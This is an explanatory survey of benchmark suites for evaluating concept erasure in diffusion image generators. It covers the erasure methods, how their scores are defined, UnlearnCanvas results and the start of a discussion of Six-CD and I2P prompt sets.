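# Benchmark Suites for Evaluating Unlearning in Diffusion Models

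## Image models, concept removal and what a benchmark suite fixes

Unlearning, or concept erasure, means changing a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The target may be a painter's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character or nudity. Ideally, the change doesn't affect anything else the generator can draw. A benchmark suite is a fixed combination of target concepts, prompts, detectors and scores that lets researchers compare unlearning methods. Several suites now exist, and the same method can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another. Much of that disagreement comes from how the generators turn text into pictures and from what each suite holds constant.

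### From prompt to picture

Most suites test methods on version 1.4 or 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. The model has a text encoder, a denoising network (the U-Net) and a decoder. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Generation works on a compressed version of the image, which starts as random noise. At each step, the U-Net estimates the noise in the compressed image and the sampling procedure removes some of it. After perhaps 50 or 100 steps, the decoder expands the clean result into pixels.

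The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers in the U-Net. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes these layers in terms of queries, keys and values. Each region of the unfinished image supplies a query $q$. Each token embedding $c$ supplies a key $k = W_k c$ and a value $v = W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are trained weight matrices. The layer compares each region's query with the keys, converts the matches into proportions, and gives the region a mix of the values in those proportions. This process links a word such as "sunflower" to visual features such as petals, which is why so many unlearning methods alter $W_k$ and $W_v$.

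The text encoder mixes information between tokens, though, so other tokens in the prompt also carry some of a word's meaning. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker and still got a picture of a puppy.

One more piece matters for later: guidance. At every step the U-Net makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one without, and the sampling procedure exaggerates the difference between them:

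$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)], \quad \alpha > 1$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the picture harder towards the prompt.

### Why remove a concept from a finished model

The training pictures come largely unfiltered from the web and include copyrighted art, personal photographs and pornography. Cleaning the data and retraining only partly worked for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that it took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a public set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0.

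Filtering the output is much cheaper than retraining, but anyone who downloads an open model can delete the filter from the code. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, want creators to be able to opt out at any time, but no developer can retrain a model for every request. Their method removes a concept in about five minutes.

### Three families of methods

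Fine-tuning methods continue training the finished model for a short while with a new objective. The best-known is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which turns guidance around. Its developers freeze one copy of the model and train another, so that the trained copy's noise prediction for the target concept points away from the concept:

$$\epsilon_{\text{trained}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

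Here $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$ are the frozen copy's predictions with and without the concept's name as the prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The procedure needs only the concept's name, not pictures. Of its two variants, ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the prompt naming the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and acts whether or not the name appears.

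Closed-form methods skip the training and compute new weights directly. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for a matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

where $E$ holds the concepts to erase and $P$ the concepts to protect. The target value $v_i^*$ is whatever the old matrix gave for a substitute, such as "art" in place of an artist's name. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute.

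Some methods intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a negative term to the guidance formula, which steers each denoising step away from the unwanted concept. A user who has the weights can switch SLD off.

Eight other methods recur in the suites:

- CA (Ablating Concepts) fine-tunes the model so that a prompt for the target gives what a broader "anchor" concept would give. "Van Gogh painting" becomes "painting".
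- FMN (Forget-Me-Not) fine-tunes the model until the target's words receive almost no attention. Unlike CA, as *EMMA* (2025) points out, it needs no replacement concept.
- SA (Selective Amnesia) trains towards a substitute concept while penalising changes to the weights that matter most for everything else.
- SalUn finds the weights most relevant to the target and retrains those towards a different concept.
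- SPM trains a small add-on for each concept and applies it according to how closely the words of the prompt relate to the target.
- Receler, by Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, puts small eraser modules after the cross-attention layers, with 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. It trains them with ESD's objective against adversarial prompts, meaning prompts that an automatic search has tuned to bring the concept back.
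- MACE uses a closed-form edit to strip traces of the target from neighbouring words, then trains one small module per concept and merges up to 100 of them.
- AdvUnlearn adds adversarial prompts to ESD's training. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that it resists attacks best when it changes the text encoder.

The boundaries between the families are loose. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) classifies MACE as closed-form editing, while *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) lists it among the training-based methods.

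### Scoring the pictures

The most direct way to score removal is to use a detector, either a classifier or a vision-language model, to classify each picture as containing the concept or not. The score is the share of pictures in one of those two groups, so it includes any mistakes the detector makes.

The CLIP score is a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no decision. CLIP is a model that places pictures and texts in one shared space, and the score is the similarity between a picture and a text in that space. Kumari and colleagues use it to measure both removal, indicated by low similarity to "Grumpy Cat", and retention, indicated by high similarity to other cat breeds on their own prompts. The absolute numbers are hard to compare across papers. For unmodified Stable Diffusion on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the ESD paper gives a CLIP score of 0.1592 and the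 UCE paper gives 31.32. Multiplying the ESD score by 100 still leaves it at about half the UCE score, even though the two papers share several authors.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of pictures. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

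A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means that two sets of images are more alike. Researchers usually compare generated images with real COCO photographs. After Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with ESD-u, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. A better FID therefore does not show that the model stayed the same. For this reason, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also computes FID between the original model's images and those of the unlearned model. FID also varies with the set-up. The medium setting of SLD scored 16.90 in its own paper and 18.71 when the ESD team ran it.

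Benchmark suites score removal in opposite directions. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses "unlearning accuracy", the share of images that a classifier does not assign to the target, so higher is better. HUB uses "target proportion", the share in which a detector finds the target, so lower is better. A target proportion of 3% corresponds to an unlearning accuracy of 97%. Huang and colleagues mix the two conventions by defining their score as the percentage of the target class "being erased" but marking lower values as better, which makes sense only if the score measures surviving targets. Under either convention, an unrecognisable image counts as a successful removal.

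### Seven choices, and Van Gogh

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a method has removed Van Gogh's style. The answer depends on at least seven decisions.

A suite first fixes the base model, because a method can only remove what that model could draw. In HUB, the detector finds Van Gogh's style in 67.9% of the relevant pictures from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it misses the style in about a third of them before any unlearning. UnlearnCanvas addresses this by first fine-tuning the model on its own pictures, in which every style is a uniform effect that the photo-editing service Fotor applied to stock photographs. This makes the style easier to recognise, but the method then has to remove Fotor's version of Van Gogh's style. Some methods do not carry over to other base models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because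 of that model's different sampling scheme, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules out MACE for image generators that do not use diffusion.

A benchmark suite also fixes the target concept, since "Van Gogh" might mean the brushwork, the man's face or a particular canvas. The number of concepts erased together matters too, and a suite that removes one painter at a time would not reveal its effect. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists with UCE, the CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.32 to 30.08, but with 500 artists it dropped to 21.06 and FID rose from about 15 to 72.

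The choice of prompt can change whether ESD-x passes a test. It works on "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" because the name triggers the erasure, but it may fail on an implicit prompt that describes swirling skies and thick paint without naming the painter. ESD-u should do better on implicit prompts, but in the ESD paper it also removed elements of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures.

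More images make it possible to detect smaller differences. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 independent images, 3.5 points with 200 and 0.5 points with 10,000. Kumari and colleagues used 200 images per concept but generated them from only 10 prompts, so the images were far from independent and the uncertainty was larger than 3.5 points.

Style is hard to detect reliably. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, and it put only 56.7% of generated pictures in the right style class. With that detector, a model that had unlearned nothing would seem to have lost many of its styles. The same type of classifier reached 98% on the uniform styles of UnlearnCanvas. HUB's vision-language detector, on a test set of five art styles, recognised 82.5% of true cases and raised a false alarm in 4.7% of the others.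 A detector with that error rate probably could not separate ESD from Receler, whose target proportions for Van Gogh in HUB are 2.9% and 1.3%. Human judgements of style are imperfect too. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a picture was by the same artist as five genuine works, and further genuine works by that artist averaged only 3.85.

The retention test probably matters most. In HUB, removing Van Gogh with ESD raises FID on COCO captions only from 13.2 to 14.4, but these captions describe everyday photographs, so the score can miss damage to other artists' styles. When Moon and colleagues prompted for "renoir", the detector found his style in nine of ten pictures from the original model, one of ten from ESD's and nine of ten from UCE's. Ten pictures is a small sample, but the gap is large. UCE left Van Gogh's style in 24% of pictures, so a researcher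 who looks only at removal will prefer ESD here, even though UCE preserves Renoir better.

Finally, the removal and retention scores have to be combined. Suppose one method scores 95 on removal and 40 on retention, and another scores 70 and 64, where higher is better on both. Their averages are 67.5 and 67, so the more destructive method ranks slightly higher. The harmonic mean, which Huang and colleagues use, is pulled down more by a low score on either measure and gives 56 and 67.

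### How researchers tested methods before the suites

Until 2024, the developers of each method mostly made these choices themselves. Zhang and colleagues counted the target concepts in ten method papers. Moon and colleagues counted the prompts per concept in six, excluding NSFW ("not safe for work") content, for which everyone used I2P. The table combines the two counts for the methods above; a dash means the count did not include that paper.

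| Method | Object targets | Style targets | Prompts per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| CA | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| UCE | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SA | 31 | 1 | 50 |
| FMN | 7 | 1 | – |
| SalUn | 11 | 0 | – |
| SPM | 24 | 5 | – |
| Receler | – | – | 50 |
| MACE | – | – | 5 |

According to UnlearnCanvas, only one of ten papers, the UCE paper, measured style removal quantitatively, and none measured how removing a style affected other concepts. In HUB's comparison, only the Receler paper tested adversarial prompts, and only the MACE paper checked closely related concepts.

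Both criticisms are a little harsh on the early papers. Kumari and colleagues reported CLIP scores for four erased styles and for related styles that the model should keep. The ESD user study covered five artists with 40 prompts each and also tested for interference with other artists. But these tests had almost nothing in common, so readers could not compare results across methods. There was also no existing image collection to standardise on. WikiArt labels styles but not objects, so it is little use for checking whether a model that has unlearned Van Gogh's style can still draw a dog.

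## UnlearnCanvas: a fully labelled grid of styles and objects

WikiArt lacks object labels, so Zhang and colleagues made their own pictures and labelled each with a style and an object. They took 20 photographs for each of 20 object classes from Pexels, a stock-photo site, and used Fotor's software to redraw each photograph in 60 styles. The objects include dogs, horses, sandwiches, waterfalls and a class called "Human". Some styles are named after painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso) or movements (Cubism, Ukiyoe), but many are just effects, such as "Gorgeous Love" and "Warm Smear".

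That makes 20 × 20 = 400 photographs and 400 × 60 = 24,000 stylised pictures, or 24,400 images altogether. *GUDA* (2026), which uses the set to study how groups of training pictures influence a model, gives the same total. The UnlearnCanvas paper also lists "15M" high-resolution images against 2M for WikiArt, but a table in its appendix gives the same two figures as pixels per image. The extra resolution probably matters little for unlearning, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally generates images of 512 × 512 pixels, or about 0.26 million pixels each.

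A full grid is useful because it includes every dog in every style. If a model that has unlearned Van Gogh draws a bad picture of a dog in Monet's style, the style and object labels help show whether the model got the style, the dog, or both wrong.

### Four phases and three scores

In the first phase, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset for 20,000 steps, with captions such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". They also trained style and object classifiers on 90% of the images, and the style classifier was 99.9% accurate on the remaining 10%. They saved the model every 1,000 steps and kept the version whose images the classifiers recognised best. They later used the same classifiers to evaluate unlearning, so the starting model had already been selected to produce images that these classifiers recognise.

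In the second phase, a method removes one concept from this model. The tests cover all 20 objects and 50 of the 60 styles, with the other ten held back for future work, so each method produces 70 unlearned models. In the third phase, each unlearned model generates images for prompts that name the removed concept and for prompts that don't. In the fourth phase, the classifiers label these images.

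Take the removal of Van Gogh's style. Let $T$ be the pictures whose prompt names Van Gogh and $R$ the pictures for all other styles. For a picture $x$, let $s(x)$ and $o(x)$ be the style and object that the classifiers assign. The three main scores are then

$$\text{UA} = \text{share of } x \in T \text{ with } s(x) \neq \text{Van Gogh}$$

$$\text{IRA} = \text{share of } x \in R \text{ with } s(x) = \text{the style in the prompt}$$

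$$\text{CRA} = \text{share of } x \in R \text{ with } o(x) = \text{the object in the prompt}$$

UA is unlearning accuracy, IRA is in-domain retain accuracy, and CRA is cross-domain retain accuracy. Higher is better for all three. When the target is an object, the two classifiers swap roles, so IRA covers the other objects and CRA covers the styles.

An unlearned model generates five pictures for each pairing of 50 styles and 20 objects, or 5,000 in total, the number *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) also reports for each removed style. If the removed style is Van Gogh, 100 of these pictures have it in the prompt. If the style classifier still assigns 2 of those 100 to Van Gogh, UA is 98%. If it gets the style right in 3,969 of the other 4,900 pictures, IRA is 81%, and if the object classifier gets the object right in 4,606 of the same 4,900, CRA is 94%. These counts are invented, but the percentages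 are close to ESD's averages over the 50 styles.

Zhang and colleagues also report FID, along with each method's running time, memory use and storage needs, which vary widely. For example, SPM took 29,700 seconds (more than eight hours), while UCE took about seven minutes.

### The 2024 results

The original comparison covers nine methods. It omits SA, which needed too much computation. Three methods are new to this report. SEOT suppresses the unwanted words while the model runs, without changing the weights. EDiff (EraseDiff) fine-tunes the cross-attention weights. SHS (ScissorHands) resets some weights and then trains the model again to repair the damage. The table gives the 2024 scores in per cent, except for FID. The average of the six accuracies is a later addition that several papers now use to rank methods.

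| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | Average | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 61.1 |
| EDiff | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 59.8 |
| CA | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 54.2 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 77.6 | 65.6 |
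| SHS | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 | 74.9 | 119.3 |
| SEOT | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 62.4 |
| FMN | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 131.4 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 62.4 | 182.0 |

ESD and UCE show why retention needs its own score. They remove styles about equally well, with unlearning accuracy (UA) of 98.6% and 98.4%, but ESD keeps 81% of the other styles and UCE only 60%. For objects drawn in other styles, ESD keeps 94% and UCE 48%.

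The average favours retention, because four of its six parts measure it. A model that had unlearned nothing would score about 0% on UA and 98% on everything else, so its average would be about 65%, higher than UCE's and only slightly below FMN's. CA leaves the target recognisable in 39% of the style pictures and 53% of the object pictures, yet it has a higher average than ESD.

The settings may also have hurt some methods. UCE needs a substitute for each target, and Zhang and colleagues used the next concept in alphabetical order. They therefore replaced Van Gogh with "Vibrant Flow", whereas UCE's developers would have used "art". They also mention no list of concepts to protect, although UCE's formula has a term for one. This may explain part of the damage, since UCE does much better in some other suites.

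Zhang and colleagues also tuned the methods differently, searching over a grid of settings for FMN and SalUn but mostly keeping the developers' recommendations for ESD and SPM. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran SalUn on the same suite with default settings. It reached a UA of 89% for Picasso and 74% for Monet, but only 26% for Van Gogh. An average of 86% over 50 styles can hide a style on which the method mostly fails, though the difference in tuning may also explain some of the gap.

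### Do distant concepts suffer more than near ones?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CRA is harder to preserve than IRA. This is surprising, because one would expect removing Van Gogh's style to degrade images in Monet's style more than images of dogs.

The 2024 data support the claim fairly well for objects but only weakly for styles. When the target is a style, CRA is below IRA for six of the nine methods in the table. The exceptions are ESD, SalUn and EDiff, and EDiff's CRA is 25 points above its IRA. When the target is an object, CRA is lower for every method except SalUn. Averaged over the methods, CRA is about 4 points below IRA for styles and 13 points below it for objects.

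In contrast, *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) later found that cross-domain retention was consistently higher than in-domain retention when various constraints were added to limit how far the weights moved. The paper tested this by removing up to 12 concepts one after another. It also removed the style "Abstractionism" and found that accuracy was lower for remaining styles whose names were more similar to "Abstractionism" in the text encoder.

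Their explanation starts from the cross-attention weights $W_k$ and $W_v$. These are linear maps, so two words with similar embeddings get similar outputs, and a change to the weights that moves one word's output tends to move the other's too.

This account fits the intuition about Monet and dogs, but it doesn't explain why CRA was lower for most methods in 2024. Perhaps those methods did such broad damage that similarity hardly mattered. UCE and FMN lost about half of the objects when they removed a style. A method that does little broad damage should show the usual pattern, with the most harm to concepts similar to the removed one. Either way, the 2024 result probably reflects the nine methods tested more than unlearning in general.

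### Removing dogs in Van Gogh's style

Since every picture has both a style label and an object label, the suite can also be used for a narrower task, such as removing "dogs in Van Gogh style" while keeping cats in Van Gogh style and dogs in Picasso style. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 such pairs with the settings from the main experiment. They replaced the retention scores with three others: style consistency (SC) for other objects in the target style, object consistency (OC) for the target object in other styles, and unrelated prompting (UP) for everything else. The table shows scores for five of the nine methods, in per cent; higher is better throughout.

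| Method | UA | SC | OC | UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| CA | 47.9 | 10.1 | 56.4 | 81.5 |
| FMN | 45.4 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 83.3 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |

ESD removed nearly everything in Van Gogh's style and nearly every dog, while most unrelated prompts still worked. It seems to have unlearned the style and the object separately instead of only their combination. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ESD's reliance on a single prompt, which doesn't define the limits of the target. SalUn was much more selective but often failed to remove the combination.

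This test defines UA more strictly than the main test does, and the definition favours methods that remove more than the target combination. A picture counts as a success only if the classifiers find neither the target style nor the target object. If the prompt is "dogs in Van Gogh style" and the model produces an ordinary photograph of a dog, the picture counts as a failure even though the combination is gone. Some of SalUn's low UA might come from pictures like this, but the published scores don't show whether it does.

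### Six removals in a row

In practice, removal requests arrive over time, so Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another, each time starting from the model left by the previous removal. After every step, they measured UA for all the styles removed so far and used the mean of IRA and CRA as the retention score. The table shows the results for three methods, in per cent.

| Method and score | 1 removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
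|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, UA for the first style | 100 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| ESD, retention | 77 | 53 | 36 | 25 | 19 | 13 |
| SalUn, UA for the first style | 84 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 67 | 64 |
| SalUn, retention | 85 | 80 | 71 | 65 | 63 | 60 |
| UCE, UA for the first style | 93 | 95 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| UCE, retention | 81 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 13 | 11 |

Some removed styles come back after further removals. After six removals by ESD, the classifier found the first style in a quarter of the images generated from prompts for it. Zhang and colleagues call this a rebound and infer that the model had never really lost the style. Retention can also drop sharply after a single removal, as it did for UCE at the second (from 81% to 29%) and for EDiff at the third (from 89% to 14%).

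The evidence for a rebound is stronger for SalUn than for ESD. By the sixth removal, ESD's model got only 13% of the retained concepts right, so some of the images classified as Van Gogh or Cartoon might be broken pictures that the classifier mislabelled. SalUn's model still got 60% right, so the return of its first style is harder to explain this way. UCE shows no rebound, but its model can barely draw anything, so a removed style would be unlikely to reappear.

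Lee and colleagues extended the test to 12 removals, with separate sequences of styles and objects, using CA and a newer related method called SculpMem. Retention collapsed again, but UA stayed high. CA's UA was already high on its first target, whereas it averaged only 61% for styles in the 2024 table. The rebound may therefore depend on the method and on how aggressively the researchers apply it.

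They traced the collapse to the model's weights, which move further from their original values with each successive removal. When they instead went back to the original model and removed all the targets so far together, the distance stayed nearly constant and the model retained far more. The sequential models still drifted further when both approaches used a similar number of training steps, so longer training doesn't fully explain the drift. However, starting again takes more computation with every request.

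### Ruined pictures and the meaning of UA

For each removed object, Zhang and colleagues also checked which label the classifier gave the new pictures, and called the most common change the "unlearning direction". With ESD, most objects turned into "Sea" or "Trees", while with SalUn they turned into 11 different objects. The results differ because SalUn trains with a random replacement for each target and ESD uses none. ESD's example pictures contain no clear object, only textures that look a little like waves or foliage.

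The object classifier has to choose one of 20 classes, and it apparently labels such textures "Sea" or "Trees". UA therefore counts each of these pictures as a successful removal when the target is a dog or a sandwich. The same kind of ruined picture lowers UA when the target is the sea. ESD's UA was relatively low for that target because the new pictures still looked like waves.

The other scores partly reflect this problem. ESD's low retention after object removal, with IRA of 56% and CRA of 44%, suggests that the model has been damaged. But the paper defines IRA and CRA using only prompts that don't include the removed concept, so they don't measure whether a model can still draw a dog when asked for "dogs in Van Gogh style" after Van Gogh's style has been removed. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang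 and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures in which SalUn, after the removal of Monet's style, fails to draw the requested object, and those pictures also get full marks on UA.

Cho and colleagues question UA on different grounds. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas without any pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, to see how a model behaves when it hasn't been trained on those styles. When prompted for Van Gogh, the model produced pictures in a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Repeating the training with other random seeds gave much the same result. The model's UA was 99% to 100%. ESD also reached 100%, but its pictures had almost no style.

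To measure the difference, they generated pictures with both models and compared how probable each picture was under each model. With $p_r$ for the model that never saw the style and $p_u$ for the unlearned one, both given the same prompt, the score is

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

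Zero means the two models behave identically. Calculating the exact probabilities for a diffusion model takes too much computation, so Cho and colleagues estimated them from the errors in noise prediction. For Van Gogh, two models that had never seen the style differed by 1.9. The difference from such a model was 108 before unlearning, 209 after ESD and 328 after EDiff. By this measure, both methods moved the model further from the state that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

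How much this matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. If the goal is only to stop imitations of Van Gogh, it doesn't matter whether the model draws a plain dog or a brown and blue one, and UA is more relevant than FADE. The difference does matter if the model should look as though it had never seen the pictures. Cho and colleagues point out that an outsider could work out which style had been removed by noticing which style name produces pictures with no style.

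### What lies outside the grid

The suite's styles are Fotor effects, which the model learned from 400 pictures each shortly before the test. Stable Diffusion had already learned some of these styles from web images. If a method removes Fotor's version of Van Gogh, the model could fall back on the version it learned earlier. The style classifier was trained only on Fotor's version, so it might not recognise the result. UA would then count the style as removed, and no other score in the suite would reveal the mistake.

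The prompts all follow one template, "An image of {object} in {style} style", so they always contain the target's name. This suits ESD-x, the variant that Zhang and colleagues tested, but leaves out implicit prompts. They also ran a separate test with adversarial prompts, in which UA fell below 60% for every method.

The set also contains no NSFW pictures or named people. "Human" is a class like "Horse", so the suite can test whether a model has stopped drawing people in general, but not whether it has stopped drawing a particular celebrity's face.

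UnlearnCanvas's classes are also broad and mostly unrelated. Cheng and colleagues criticised this and tested finer distinctions, such as one bird species among 200. Their method, MiM-MU, fine-tunes the model so that a prompt for the target produces what the original model would draw with no prompt. On UnlearnCanvas, it keeps more than 90% of other concepts. On the birds, it kept only 47.5% of the closely related species, compared with 78.3% for SalUn, which retrained the model on pictures of those same species.

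Retention scores on a fixed grid can miss damage to the model's other abilities. SalUn's training includes pictures of other concepts so that the model can relearn what it would otherwise lose. If those pictures come from the grid, the model trains on the same concepts that the suite later tests. Cheng and colleagues tested the model outside the grid by generating pictures for COCO captions. FID rose from 37.3 before unlearning to 49.7 after SalUn, although the CLIP score barely moved (0.2780 to 0.2761). SalUn has the best average of the nine original methods, but its IRA and CRA don't reflect this damage.

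MiM-MU, which uses no such practice pictures, improved FID, lowering it to 34.4. Cheng and colleagues argue that the suite's first phase, fine-tuning on stylised pictures, had made the model worse at ordinary photographs before any unlearning began, and that MiM-MU reversed some of that.

### Scores since 2025

The highest scores now come from methods that do not change the generator's weights. Three of them, SAeUron, SAEmnesia and SAEParate, attach a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. These methods suppress the features that belong to the target. Two others edit the prompt's embedding. Semantic Surgery subtracts a direction that represents the target. HGSS, introduced in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai,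 Zou and colleagues, 2026), adds a dictionary of word relations to decide which words in the prompt to edit.

The table combines results from Dai and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which presents SAEParate. It includes SDD, an older fine-tuning method that Cheng and colleagues added to the comparison, and repeats SalUn's 2024 scores for reference. All figures are percentages.

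| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEParate | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| HGSS | 95.3 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Semantic Surgery | 92.7 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 95.5 |
| SAEmnesia | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 94.8 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
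| SalUn (2024) | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 92.4 |
| MiM-MU | 80.1 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 89.4 |
| SDD | 83.8 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 81.0 |

Among the best methods, the gap between near and distant concepts has almost disappeared. Progress on combinations has been even larger. SAEParate averages 94.5% over UA, SC, OC and UP, compared with 65.7% for SalUn, the best earlier method.

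However, Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate's autoencoder on prompts that use the suite's own objects and styles, with labels showing which pictures share a concept. For the combination test, the training also pushed apart pairs that shared only a style or only an object. The training prompts differ from the test prompts, but the training still targets the same distinctions that the test measures. When they trained it on only half of the styles, it still improved on SAeUron for the styles left out, which is better evidence that the approach would work outside the suite.

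It's unclear which base model HGSS was tested on. Dai and colleagues describe it as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no fine-tuning, whereas the suite uses its own fine-tuned version of 1.5. An ordinary 1.4 model seems unlikely to draw "Gorgeous Love" or "Warm Smear" well enough to reach an IRA of 97%, so the description may apply only to their other experiments. HGSS also leads Semantic Surgery by only 0.3 points, and it loses 3.6 points on each of the two object-retention scores. Dai and colleagues developed HGSS mainly for cases that the grid doesn't contain, such as a prompt for a poodle when the target is "mammal".

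Small differences between papers probably mean little. SAeUron averages 90.0% over the three object scores in the tables of both Kim and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, but 82.3% on the same suite in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026). This gap of nearly 8 points is larger than the one between SAEParate and SalUn in the table above.

UA can barely separate the strongest methods on styles. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested ten styles and found that Receler and ACE reached 100% UA on every one, so any further gain had to come from retention. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) makes the task harder by removing six concepts by default, either in sequence or all together, and extends the tests to Stable Diffusion 2 and the larger SDXL.

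## Six-CD: prompts that trigger the concept, and the rest of the prompt

UnlearnCanvas can't test the removal of NSFW content. I2P is the usual prompt set for that, but most of its prompts rarely produce an unsafe picture, even from a model that has unlearned nothing, so a method can look effective without removing anything. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects prompts that trigger unwanted content more reliably and adds four categories of named concepts. It also tests in-prompt retention, which is how well a model still draws the harmless parts of a prompt that names the target concept.

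### The low yield of I2P

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built I2P in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched for each one in Lexica, a collection of Stable Diffusion pictures and the prompts users wrote for them, and took the prompts of the top 250 results. Lexica ranks pictures by their CLIP similarity to the query, so a result for "violence" may not be violent. Even if the picture is violent, the same prompt may produce a harmless one with another random seed.

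They then generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two detectors: Q16, which flags inappropriate content of any kind, and NudeNet, which they set to flag only exposed genitalia. At least one detector flagged 39% of the pictures, ranging from 34% for harassment to 52% for shocking images. Schramowski and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly 9%. Explicit nudity is much rarer. Moon and colleagues note that NudeNet gave only 2.8% of I2P pictures a nudity probability above 50%, so by that standard 97% of the pictures are clean even with unmodified Stable Diffusion.

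Schramowski and colleagues, however, wanted to measure how often a model turns real users' prompts into inappropriate pictures. Only 1.5% of their prompts contain toxic language. They also published an estimate of how often each prompt produces such pictures and marked the "hard" prompts, so later researchers could have filtered the set.

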